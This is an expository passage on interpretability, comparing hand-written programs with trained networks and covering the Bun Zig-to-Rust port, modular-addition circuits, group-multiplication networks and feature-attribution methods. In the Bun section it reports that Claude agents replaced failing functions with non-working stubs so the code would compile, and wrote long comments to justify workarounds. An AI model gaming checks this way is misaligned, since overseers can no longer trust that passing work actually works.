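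Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. He added that access to the inside is not enough, so the programmer must produce something "usefully structured". Consider a program that makes 30 if-or-else choices in a row. It has 2³⁰ possible paths, more than a billion. If the programmer can state an assertion that holds between each choice and the next, whichever branch ran, a reader can check each choice separately, for a total of 60 cases. Dijkstra hoped this would keep the effort of understanding a program roughly proportional to its length.

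A ReLU also acts as a branch, since it is either on or off. Thirty ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰ on-off patterns, although many may never occur. Anyone with the weights can see inside the network, but training doesn't supply assertions for checking it piece by piece. They may find some themselves, but short ones may not exist.

### A standard for intermediate values

We can call an intermediate value wrong only if we have a standard for what it should have been. The philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, holds that something becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". A model may contain exactly the same information as a specification, but people revise a model that disagrees with the system, whereas they repair a system that disagrees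 with its specification. Turner admits that this is an idealisation, since developers also revise specifications that turn out to be impossible or too expensive to meet.

We can write assertions for a trained network too. The counting network for XOR amounts to three assignments. We can assert that after the hidden layer, the first unit equals the number of ones in the input and the second is 1 only if both inputs are 1. These assertions imply that the output is XOR, and the proof is as sound as Hoare's. If further training turned the counting network into the difference network, both assertions would become false, but every output on the task would stay correct. People would rewrite the assertions rather than report a fault. In Turner's terms, these assertions are a model of the network, whereas a programmer's assertions can be part of the specification.

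Programmers can also change their intermediate assertions, but they then have to check whatever relied on the old ones. If another part of the doubling-first program prints the value of y after the first statement and labels it "twice n", switching to the adding-first method introduces a bug even though the final result is still right.

A hidden activation is wrong in one sense if a hardware fault, such as a memory error, gives the unit a value other than the one its weights and inputs determine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a software system as a series of levels: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and physical execution. Each level sets the standard for the one below it, so developers can trace a failure to inconsistent requirements, an unsuitable algorithm, a mistake in the source code or a broken chip. A trained network has a specification,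 its data and loss, and its weights set a standard for the hardware, but there is no stated algorithm that the weights are supposed to carry out. If an output is wrong when the data and hardware are both in order, no standard identifies a particular layer as the source of the error.

In ordinary code, programmers record their standards in several ways. A variable's name may show what it is for, and its type limits the values it can hold. Dijkstra gives the example of a variable that counts the lines printed on the current page. Just after the program prints a line and before it adds 1, the count is one too low. So to know whether a value is wrong, one has to know both what it is for and what point the program has reached.

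Programmers give each module or subroutine a contract of preconditions and postconditions. Hoare noted that they can then replace any subroutine with another that meets the same contract. Each contract is itself an input-output specification that leaves the steps inside the subroutine open. A hand-written program therefore has specifications at many points inside it, though not for every step, while a network trained only on outputs has one specification, at the end.

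The programmer can also help when the records don't. *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* (Petricek, 2020) notes that it should be possible to find somebody who knows, or once knew, why each line of an ordinary program is there. To understand a single weight, one would have to go back through the entire learning process, and would find only that a series of small changes to the weight had helped to reduce the loss. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the theory of a program its developers share, which lets them modify it sensibly, matters more than its documentation. But developers forget and change jobs, so this knowledge of a hand-written program can be lost too.

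### Compilers and binaries

An optimising compiler translates source code into machine instructions and changes the steps to make the program faster. It may turn both 2n + 2 programs into the same single instruction, which calculates the answer without storing 2n or n + 1. The programmer's intermediate assertion then doesn't describe any value in the running machine. So even good source code does not always describe accurately how the machine gets the answer. The proof still shows that the output is right, provided the compiler preserves the program's behaviour.

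What counts as behaviour is not always obvious. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, provides an example. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator, Jarred Sumner, had it translated from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. One of Bun's tests gave a parser 25,000 nested tables and checked that it reported an error instead of crashing. After the translation the test failed, because the parser read the whole input successfully. Rust's compiler marks when a function's variables are no longer in use, which allows other variables to reuse their memory, so the parser no longer ran out of memory. The amount of memory a function uses is normally an internal matter, but this test depended on it, so it became part of the required behaviour.

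In the other case, an assertion in the Zig code added a file to a list that Bun uses to reload web pages during development, and then checked the result. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler deletes from release builds, so in those builds the file was never added and reloading broke for some projects. The compiler had followed the rules of Rust, so the fault was in the source code, and the developers could identify the line responsible.

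A binary shipped without its source code lacks the comments and usually most of the names and types. Someone studying it is in much the same position as someone studying a network's weights, because they can read and rerun every instruction but have to work out what the values are for. Some of the author's structure may survive. Willison (2026) searched the binary of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for readable text and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including one for a development server and one for a bundler. These names show how the developers of Bun, the JavaScript runtime included in the binary, divided up their program, but not what any particular value means.

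If a hand-written program's source code is missing, it could still turn up and show whether someone has interpreted a variable as the programmer intended, although after optimisation it does not always show what the machine does. An ordinary trained network has no such source code to find. Researchers get a similar check when they test explanation methods on a microprocessor or on compiled transformers, whose workings they already know.

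### Code that AI agents write

AI agents can now write large programs, which people may accept because they pass their tests. These programs are source code, but selecting them resembles training because the agent keeps revising until the outputs are right. The translation of Bun is a well-documented case, though the documentation is Sumner's own. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model he used.

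Up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days, when the whole test suite passed on all six platforms. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run on both versions. On one platform, the suite ran about 1.39 million checks.

Sumner didn't rely on the tests alone. When he told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the job. He stopped this by changing the instructions. Other agents checked the translation against a porting guide and the Zig original, and Sumner read a lot of the two versions side by side. In one case, a reviewer found code that called a library to close a connection and then freed memory the library was still using. The code compiled and looked plausible. The reviewer could identify the fault without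 seeing a wrong output, because that memory must remain valid until the library has finished closing the connection.

After the tests had passed, the developers found 19 regressions, all of which they have since fixed. One involved a constant that sets how much space Bun allocates at a time for long file names. An agent had written 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment saying it was a stand-in until a later phase. This reduced the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests didn't reveal the problem, but anyone who compared the constant with the original, or read the comment, could have seen that it was wrong.

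Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust version. This is plausible because the agents were closely translating an existing program, so most of the reasons for its steps carried over. If agents wrote a new program from tests alone and nobody read it, it's possible that nobody would ever have known why a given line was there. The program would still have names and comments, but they might be inaccurate. A compiler checks types, but it doesn't check that a variable called "total" holds a total. Sumner's agents began adding suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds, and he told the reviewers to reject code that needed such comments.

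Hand-written code also contains misleading names, but developers correct them when they notice, and so treat a name as a standard the code has to meet. They could adopt the names an agent chooses in the same way. Until somebody does, those names are closer to the labels that someone interpreting a network gives its hidden units, although the code's types and the contracts of any libraries it uses already apply.

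### Differences of kind and of degree

Most differences between hand-written programs and trained networks are differences of degree. Programs vary in length, readability, surviving documentation, and whether anybody remembers the reasons for their steps. An old binary with millions of instructions can be much harder to understand than a network with two hidden units. Correctness proofs don't sharply separate the two either. Most programs have no such proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 1979 objection by De Millo and colleagues that these proofs tend to be too long and cumbersome to help a reader see why the program is correct.

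Programmers who write a program by hand set many standards for what should happen between input and output, even if they record them badly or later lose the records. A network trained only on its outputs has no such standards above the level of its arithmetic, however small and readable it is. This is a difference in kind, but it doesn't exactly match the distinction between code and weights. Code that people accept on tests alone and never read may have few internal standards, and developers can give a network some by specifying target values for its hidden units.

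A programmer who finds that a variable meant to hold 2n holds n + 1 has found either a bug or an outdated assertion, and must decide which. But if a researcher expects a hidden unit in a trained network to detect that both inputs are 1, and finds that it is also active when only one of them is, the mistake is in the researcher's description.

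## Do networks trained to the same behaviour compute it in the same way?

Training may not produce every computation that a specification allows. Both the counting network and the difference network compute XOR, but if training always produced the counting network, explaining one trained network would explain them all. Researchers test this by training many networks on the same task and comparing them. Their intermediate steps and their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs are more useful to compare than their raw weights, because reordering and rescaling units can give equivalent networks different weights.

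### Equal scores and different functions

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To find out whether such models are interchangeable, they used stress tests, which check a model on inputs chosen to probe some property that matters in practice. Identically trained models should all fail in the same way if the training data misrepresent the real task, but in different ways if the data fit several functions.

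One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not the two numbers. Infections grow at a rate of 0.3 per day both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. But in the model, infections peak at about 3% of the population in the first case and about 40% in the second. A fitting procedure can return either pair, depending on where it starts searching.

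D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real data, using linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another, so researchers usually keep just one from each cluster. They built 1,000 models that kept different variants. The models performed about equally well on held-out data from British people, who also made up most of the training set. On data from people classed as "non-British", their accuracy varied far more, and a model's rank on the British data poorly predicted its rank on the other data (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model that used the standard method for choosing variants did slightly better than the rest on the British data but no better on the other data.

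The researchers made these 1,000 models differ on purpose. With neural networks, they changed only small details of training, such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They trained 50 copies of a common image classifier, and all of them scored within a fraction of a percentage point of 75.9% on the standard test images. D'Amour and colleagues report that a score like this leaves substantial doubt about how a copy will perform on other kinds of images. They found underspecification in every application they tried, including medical imaging and language.

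Models that behave differently under a stress test have learned different functions, so it isn't surprising if they also work differently inside. To test whether networks can compute the same function in different ways, researchers have used tasks small enough to check every input.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. On a clock face, where n is 12, three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with n = 59, which gives 3,481 input pairs. They then compared networks that got every held-out pair right.

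Such a network first turns each input number into a list of values, its embedding, which it learns in training. In many of the networks, the embeddings placed the 59 numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle

θₐ = 2πka/59

Here k is a whole number called the frequency. When k is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, and for other values of k they go round in a different order. The embedding contains only the coordinates of the point, cos θₐ and sin θₐ, not the angle itself.

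The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described in a similar transformer, adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates:

- cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b
- sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

For 10 + 3 on a clock face, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network then scores every possible answer, giving the highest score to the one whose point is closest to the computed point. The multiplication comes from attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each position in the input takes from the others. Because these proportions depend on the input, attention can multiply one input by another.

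The Pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points instead. The midpoint is

cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × ( cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2) )

The part in the large brackets depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. Here are four pairs that add up to 1 on a clock face.

| Pair | Angles | Midpoint's distance from centre | Midpoint's direction | Direction doubled |
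|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 0° and 30° | 0.97 | 15° | 30° |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 0.26 | 15° | 30° |
| 9 + 4 | 270° and 120° | 0.26 | 195° | 390°, or 30° |
| 7 + 6 | 210° and 180° | 0.97 | 195° | 390°, or 30° |

Doubling the direction's angle gives the right answer on either side of the centre. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so the Pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply its inputs.

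The algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got every pair right.

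Each circle contributes to the score of a possible answer c as follows, where w = 2πk/59:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza scores are both highest when c is the right answer, but in the Pizza algorithm all the scores shrink as the two inputs get further apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. In one network, after they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. So the networks give the same answers but different scores, and whether they compute the same function depends on which counts as the output.

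Zhong and colleagues added a setting called the attention rate to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. At a rate of 1, attention works normally. At 0, every position takes equally from all the others, so attention can't multiply the inputs. One-layer networks of a fixed width used the Pizza algorithm at low rates and the Clock algorithm at high rates, with a sharp transition in between. The transition came at a higher rate in wider networks, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may have combined both algorithms. The choice of algorithm therefore depended on architectural details unrelated to addition.

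These results cover only a minority of the networks. Circular embeddings appeared in 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy, and in between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. The test for circles was strict, so some of the other networks may have had nearly circular embeddings. But some had embeddings along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work.

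### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem splits a large problem into smaller ones. For example, because 91 = 7 × 13, one can identify any number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number below 91 that is in both cosets.

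This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. But McCracken and colleagues noticed that a hidden unit with a given frequency is active for numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and they call such a set an approximate coset. On the circle with frequency 17, each step adds 7, so the neighbours of 20 are 6, 13, 27 and 34. On the circle with frequency 3, each step adds 20, so the neighbours of 20 are 39, 0, 40 and 1. Only 20 is in both sets. Real units are active over wider ranges than this, and the network adds up their contributions instead of computing an exact overlap.

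The number of frequencies a network needs grows only slowly with n. If the network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a fraction δ of its own value, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a 90% chance of a lead of more than a tenth, this gives five frequencies when n is 59 and nine when n is 5,900.

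McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on transformers with and without learned attention, and on feedforward networks, with one to four layers. In most cases they could replace the units with simple waves, or sums of them, without making the network less accurate. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of n, as predicted. When n was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. Feedforward networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings were an exception, because they used every available frequency. The researchers don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this.

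They use "abstract algorithm" for a template that leaves details to the implementation, as mergesort does. At this level, the Clock and Pizza algorithms are two implementations of one algorithm. As Blass and colleagues argued, whether that makes them the same can depend on what one wants the algorithm for. Someone predicting how many frequencies a network will use can treat the two as the same, but predicting which pairs of numbers will get weak scores requires knowing that the Pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers, a detail the template leaves out.

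Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), arguing that the two kinds of network are nearly the same even in their intermediate steps. They grouped the hidden units by frequency and looked at the shape that the 3,481 input pairs form in each group's activations. Three shapes are relevant for a single frequency.

| What the units represent | Shape | Distinct points for 3,481 pairs |
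|---|---|---|
| Both inputs' points, kept separate | Torus (the surface of a ring) | 3,481 |
| The two points added together | Disc | 1,770 |
| The point for the answer | Circle | 59 |

All three shapes are consistent with the required outputs, because each merges only pairs with the same answer. The disc merges each pair with its reverse, such as 3 + 10 with 10 + 3, and the circle merges all pairs with the same sum.

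Zhong and colleagues' account implies that a Clock network should have the circle immediately after attention, while a Pizza network should have the disc. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network and found the disc there too. They then trained hundreds of one-layer networks and recorded which pairs activated each unit most strongly. The patterns were very similar whether attention was learned or constant, though a statistical test could tell them apart. Only feedforward networks that received the two embeddings side by side produced the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

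This is good evidence against the original description of what a Clock network does just after attention, but it doesn't show that the networks are the same throughout, since two networks can share a pattern of activity in one layer and use it differently in the next. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that hidden units in the Clock network are also most active when the two inputs are close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza algorithm. Yet the final scores of the two published networks depend on that distance to very different degrees. On a measure that is 0 when the right answer's score depends only on the distance between the inputs, and near 1 when distance hardly matters, the Pizza network's value was 0.17 and the Clock network's was 0.85.

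The task doesn't require the circles either, since a table of 3,481 answers would do. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) try to explain why training produces them. A well-known theory of classifiers predicts that a network choosing between 97 answers will spread its output weights as far apart as possible, which takes 96 dimensions. In their networks, two dimensions were enough. According to Tan and colleagues, spreading the weights out reduces the loss by at most a fixed amount, however many answers there are. But training usually also penalises large weights, and a circle reduces this penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of answers. With enough answers, even a small penalty makes the circle the better solution. They argue that the output weights form a circle first and then pull the embeddings into the same plane.

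If this is right, the penalty on weights rules out some of the ways a network could produce the required outputs. But much of the argument assumes that the output weights already lie in a single plane, so it doesn't explain why Zhong and colleagues' networks used several circles, or why most of those networks failed the test for circular embeddings.

### Two explanations of networks that combine shuffles

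People describe the same results on modular addition at different levels. For a related task, two teams studied the same kind of network and proposed different mechanisms.

Shuffling five cards twice is equivalent to some single shuffle. The 120 possible shuffles form the group S₅, and they make 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives two shuffles and must output the combined one. Both teams used a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs.

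Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed the first explanation in 2023. It uses representations, which assign a matrix, or grid of numbers, to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. In the simplest useful case, each matrix is a single number, which is 1 if the shuffle consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. According to this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer.

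Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in that simplest case. Instead, nearly every hidden unit responded to which coset a shuffle belongs to. One example of a coset is all the shuffles that move card 1 to a particular place.

A typical unit checks whether card 1 ends up in place 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to place k, and the second moves the card in place m to place 5. Card 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when k = m. The unit receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first shuffle, depending on k, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the second, depending on m. These values cancel exactly when k = m, so if the unit is active, card 1 is not in place 5. A ReLU is also off when the total is negative, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. The results for all 25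 combinations of card and place together identify the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested some unusual predictions of this explanation on 128 networks. If only cancellation between the two values matters, reversing both signs should not reduce accuracy, but reversing one should reduce it sharply. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should improve performance, because a single unit could then detect both positive and negative totals. This change reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, even though training had never used absolute values.

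In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed that these results are weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they seem. They repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had correctly described individual units but had not explained how the units work together. In every network they examined, each unit used a single irreducible representation, as the first team had said, and was nearly constant on cosets, as the second had said. But the first team didn't show how ReLUs could multiply matrices. The second team specified when a unit's two values cancel but not how large the total should be when they don't. Many sets of weights fit the second team's description, and some would give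 wrong answers.

Their own explanation starts from a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange among themselves. For the most common representation in these networks, which has four dimensions, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors. The network has a hidden unit for every pair of vectors b and b′ from the set. For input shuffles x and y, the unit computes

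max(0, bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

where ρ(x) is the matrix for x, and a is one more vector that all the units share. The unit then adds a multiple of −bᵀρ(z)b′ to the score of each possible answer z. The formula contains entries of the representation's matrices, which is what Chughtai and his co-authors had noticed. And because many shuffles move a given vector to the same place, each part of the formula is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found.

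The explanation also accounts for a result that the first study left unexplained. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, and networks learn one much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the more common representation and ten for the less common one, so a complete circuit needs 25 units for the former and 100 for the latter.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

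Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove how accurate each network is. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs establishes its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to skip most of that computation, and it can do so safely only if it relies on a regularity the network really has. Dijkstra's assertions save a reader work in the same way.

To produce the proof, a program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In that network, an answer's score depends only on how the answer differs from the right one, so the right answer leads by the same amount for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and a single run is enough to find that lead. The program then calculates, for each pair, how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 10, for example, and the differences can reduce it by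 at most 6, the real network must be correct on that pair. If they could reduce it by 12, the program doesn't count the pair as correct.

The accuracy that the program guarantees is never higher than the network's real accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation makes the idealised network differ a lot from the real one, which lowers the guarantee. So when the program quickly proves that a network is nearly always right, the network must closely match the explanation in the ways that the proof uses, though the proof doesn't rule out another description that works equally well.

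Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ from different random weights. Running a network on every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The proofs took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. They guaranteed nothing for about half, so the mean guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%. A program based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network.

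Wu and colleagues looked into the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks didn't fit their explanation. In some, the vector a was not the same for all units. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no unit. Wu and colleagues think these networks may be approximating the full sum with only some of its terms. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the mean guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

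These networks had the same architecture, were trained on the same task and gave the same answers, but they didn't all work in the same way. An explanation based on only one of them could easily fail for nearly half of the others. But by the standard of either earlier explanation, the networks were all alike, because each had units that used a single representation and were nearly constant on cosets. The difference became visible only when Wu and colleagues looked for an explanation detailed enough to support a proof.

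A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The coset explanation is partly right but still guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues admit they may have made its program more pessimistic than necessary. They also decided which networks didn't fit after seeing which proofs had failed, although anyone can check the two problems directly in the weights.

The failure of the coset proofs also matters for modular addition. McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets, and cite Stander and colleagues' results as support. That may well describe the units accurately, but for S₅ it leaves out too much to explain why the network gets the right answer.

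### Matching brackets without looking at them

Many attempts to explain transformers start with attention patterns, because these show directly which earlier parts of the input a network is drawing on. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much these patterns reveal. They used networks that read brackets of several types and predict what can come next. The brackets have to match, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A set of valid strings like this is called a Dyck language, and they limited how deeply the brackets could be nested.

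A programmer would probably solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. The bracket on top determines which closing bracket is allowed next. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns that look like a stack, with the network attending mainly to the last unmatched opening bracket.

Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with very different attention patterns. They assumed that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer must then satisfy a "balance condition": for any matched pair, the difference between the attention scores of the two brackets must be the same whichever closing bracket the network has just read. This is because adding a matched pair such as "()" to the earlier text doesn't change what can come next. If each pair had even a small effect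 on the prediction, enough pairs would outweigh everything else, so the effects of the two brackets have to cancel.

Even a network that attends equally to every position meets this condition. After "[(){", for example, the second layer can add up a contribution from each bracket, with those of "(" and ")" cancelling. This leaves the contributions of "[" at the first level and "{" at the second, from which the layer's feedforward part can compute that "}" is the only closing bracket allowed. Because the attention is uniform, its pattern contains no trace of the stack.

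Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that all reached at least 97% accuracy. The attention patterns differed widely between networks, and most didn't look like a stack. Networks that came closer to satisfying the balance condition tended to generalise better, and adding a penalty for violating it during training improved performance on longer strings. As in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, good performance on the training distribution didn't determine how well a network would do beyond it.

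Wen and colleagues criticise methods that look at one component at a time, and say their criticism doesn't apply to attempts to work out a whole circuit. A flat attention pattern is puzzling only to someone who hasn't seen how the rest of the layer uses it. In their example, the information about which brackets match is in the contributions that cancel, and a picture of the attention pattern doesn't show these contributions.

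## What can be recovered from outputs alone, including a model's own account?

Many widely used explanation methods study how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, without examining its internal parts. A bank might use such a method to tell an applicant why a model refused a loan, and an eye specialist might use one to see which parts of a scan led to a diagnosis. People can also ask a language model how it reached its answer.

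### Dividing an output among the inputs

Feature attribution scores how much each feature of an input, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income, contributed to the output. Most methods measure this against a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image.

One method is based on the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a shared cost. It starts at the baseline, changes the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The order can affect these changes, so the method averages them over all possible orders. For XOR with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), there are two orders.

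| Order | Outputs along the way | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 0, 1, 0 | +1 | −1 |
| x₂ first | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Both attributions are zero, although changing either input alone would change the output. The zeros mean only that each input's positive and negative contributions cancel.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this idea to machine-learning models. An image with 10,000 pixels has far too many orders to try them all, so the software estimates the average from a sample of them.

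A local surrogate model is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed one such method, LIME. To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME makes many copies with random words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and presents the word weights as the explanation.

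Ribeiro and his colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words LIME ranked as most important included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy score did not reveal.

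LIME can explain an output only in terms of the parts of the input it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain why. The model may also be too irregular near the input for any weighted sum of parts to fit it well, though LIME can measure how well the sum fits.

LIME and the standard version of SHAP only query the model, so they don't require access to its weights. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Calculating it exactly usually requires the weights, but someone without them can estimate it by querying the model on two nearby inputs.

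The gradient alone can miss a feature that matters. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output differs from its value at the baseline x = 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

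attribution of a feature = (its value − its baseline value) × its average gradient along the line

In this example, the gradient is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both complete, meaning that their attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

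Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same change in output differently among the inputs. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each number ½. Sundararajan and his co-authors call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

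### The same function gets the same attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance. Under this axiom, if two networks give the same output for every possible input, an attribution method must give them the same attributions, however differently they work inside. They illustrate it with two networks:

- network F = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- network G = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

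The networks F and G give the same output for every input, but their internal values can differ. For the input (3, 1), both output 1, although the first unit's value is 3 in F and 2 in G. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns attributions of 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, give different attributions for F and G because their rules for passing attribution back through the layers depend on how the network divides the calculation.

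A method that satisfies the axiom can't distinguish a lookup table from a multi-step procedure. For the two-digit adding machine described earlier, with 10 + 10 as the baseline, the Shapley values for 36 + 59 are 26 and 49 whether the machine carries digits or looks up the answer, because the calculation uses only the machine's answers.

Attributions that depend only on a model's input-output function are useful when the question is about that function. An applicant who asks whether a higher income would have changed a bank's decision should get the same answer after an engineer rewrites the software without changing what it does. The same is true for a hospital checking whether its model reacts to a watermark on X-rays, or a researcher looking for quirks such as a reaction to the word "Posting". If the attributions changed when the function didn't, they would reflect something irrelevant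 to these questions.

The axiom is a drawback when the question is about what happens between input and output, such as where a model stores a piece of knowledge. Sundararajan and his co-authors acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

The axiom also doesn't cover networks that agree only on the task's inputs. For example, when both inputs are ½, the counting network for XOR outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. With (½, ½) as the baseline for the input (1, 1), each input's Shapley value is −½ for the counting network and 0 for the difference network.

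This happens with real data as well. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks for each of five financial datasets, changing only the random initial weights. Networks with similar accuracy often gave inconsistent attributions for the same person, so the explanation an applicant receives may depend on those initial weights. The training left out common techniques that limit variation between networks, so attributions may differ less in practice. Averaging several networks made the attributions more consistent, but the average is a new function, and its attributions don't explain any one of the original networks.

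*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that this conflict is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. If two equally good models rely on two such features in opposite orders of importance, no single ranking can be faithful to both.

### What attributions can miss about behaviour

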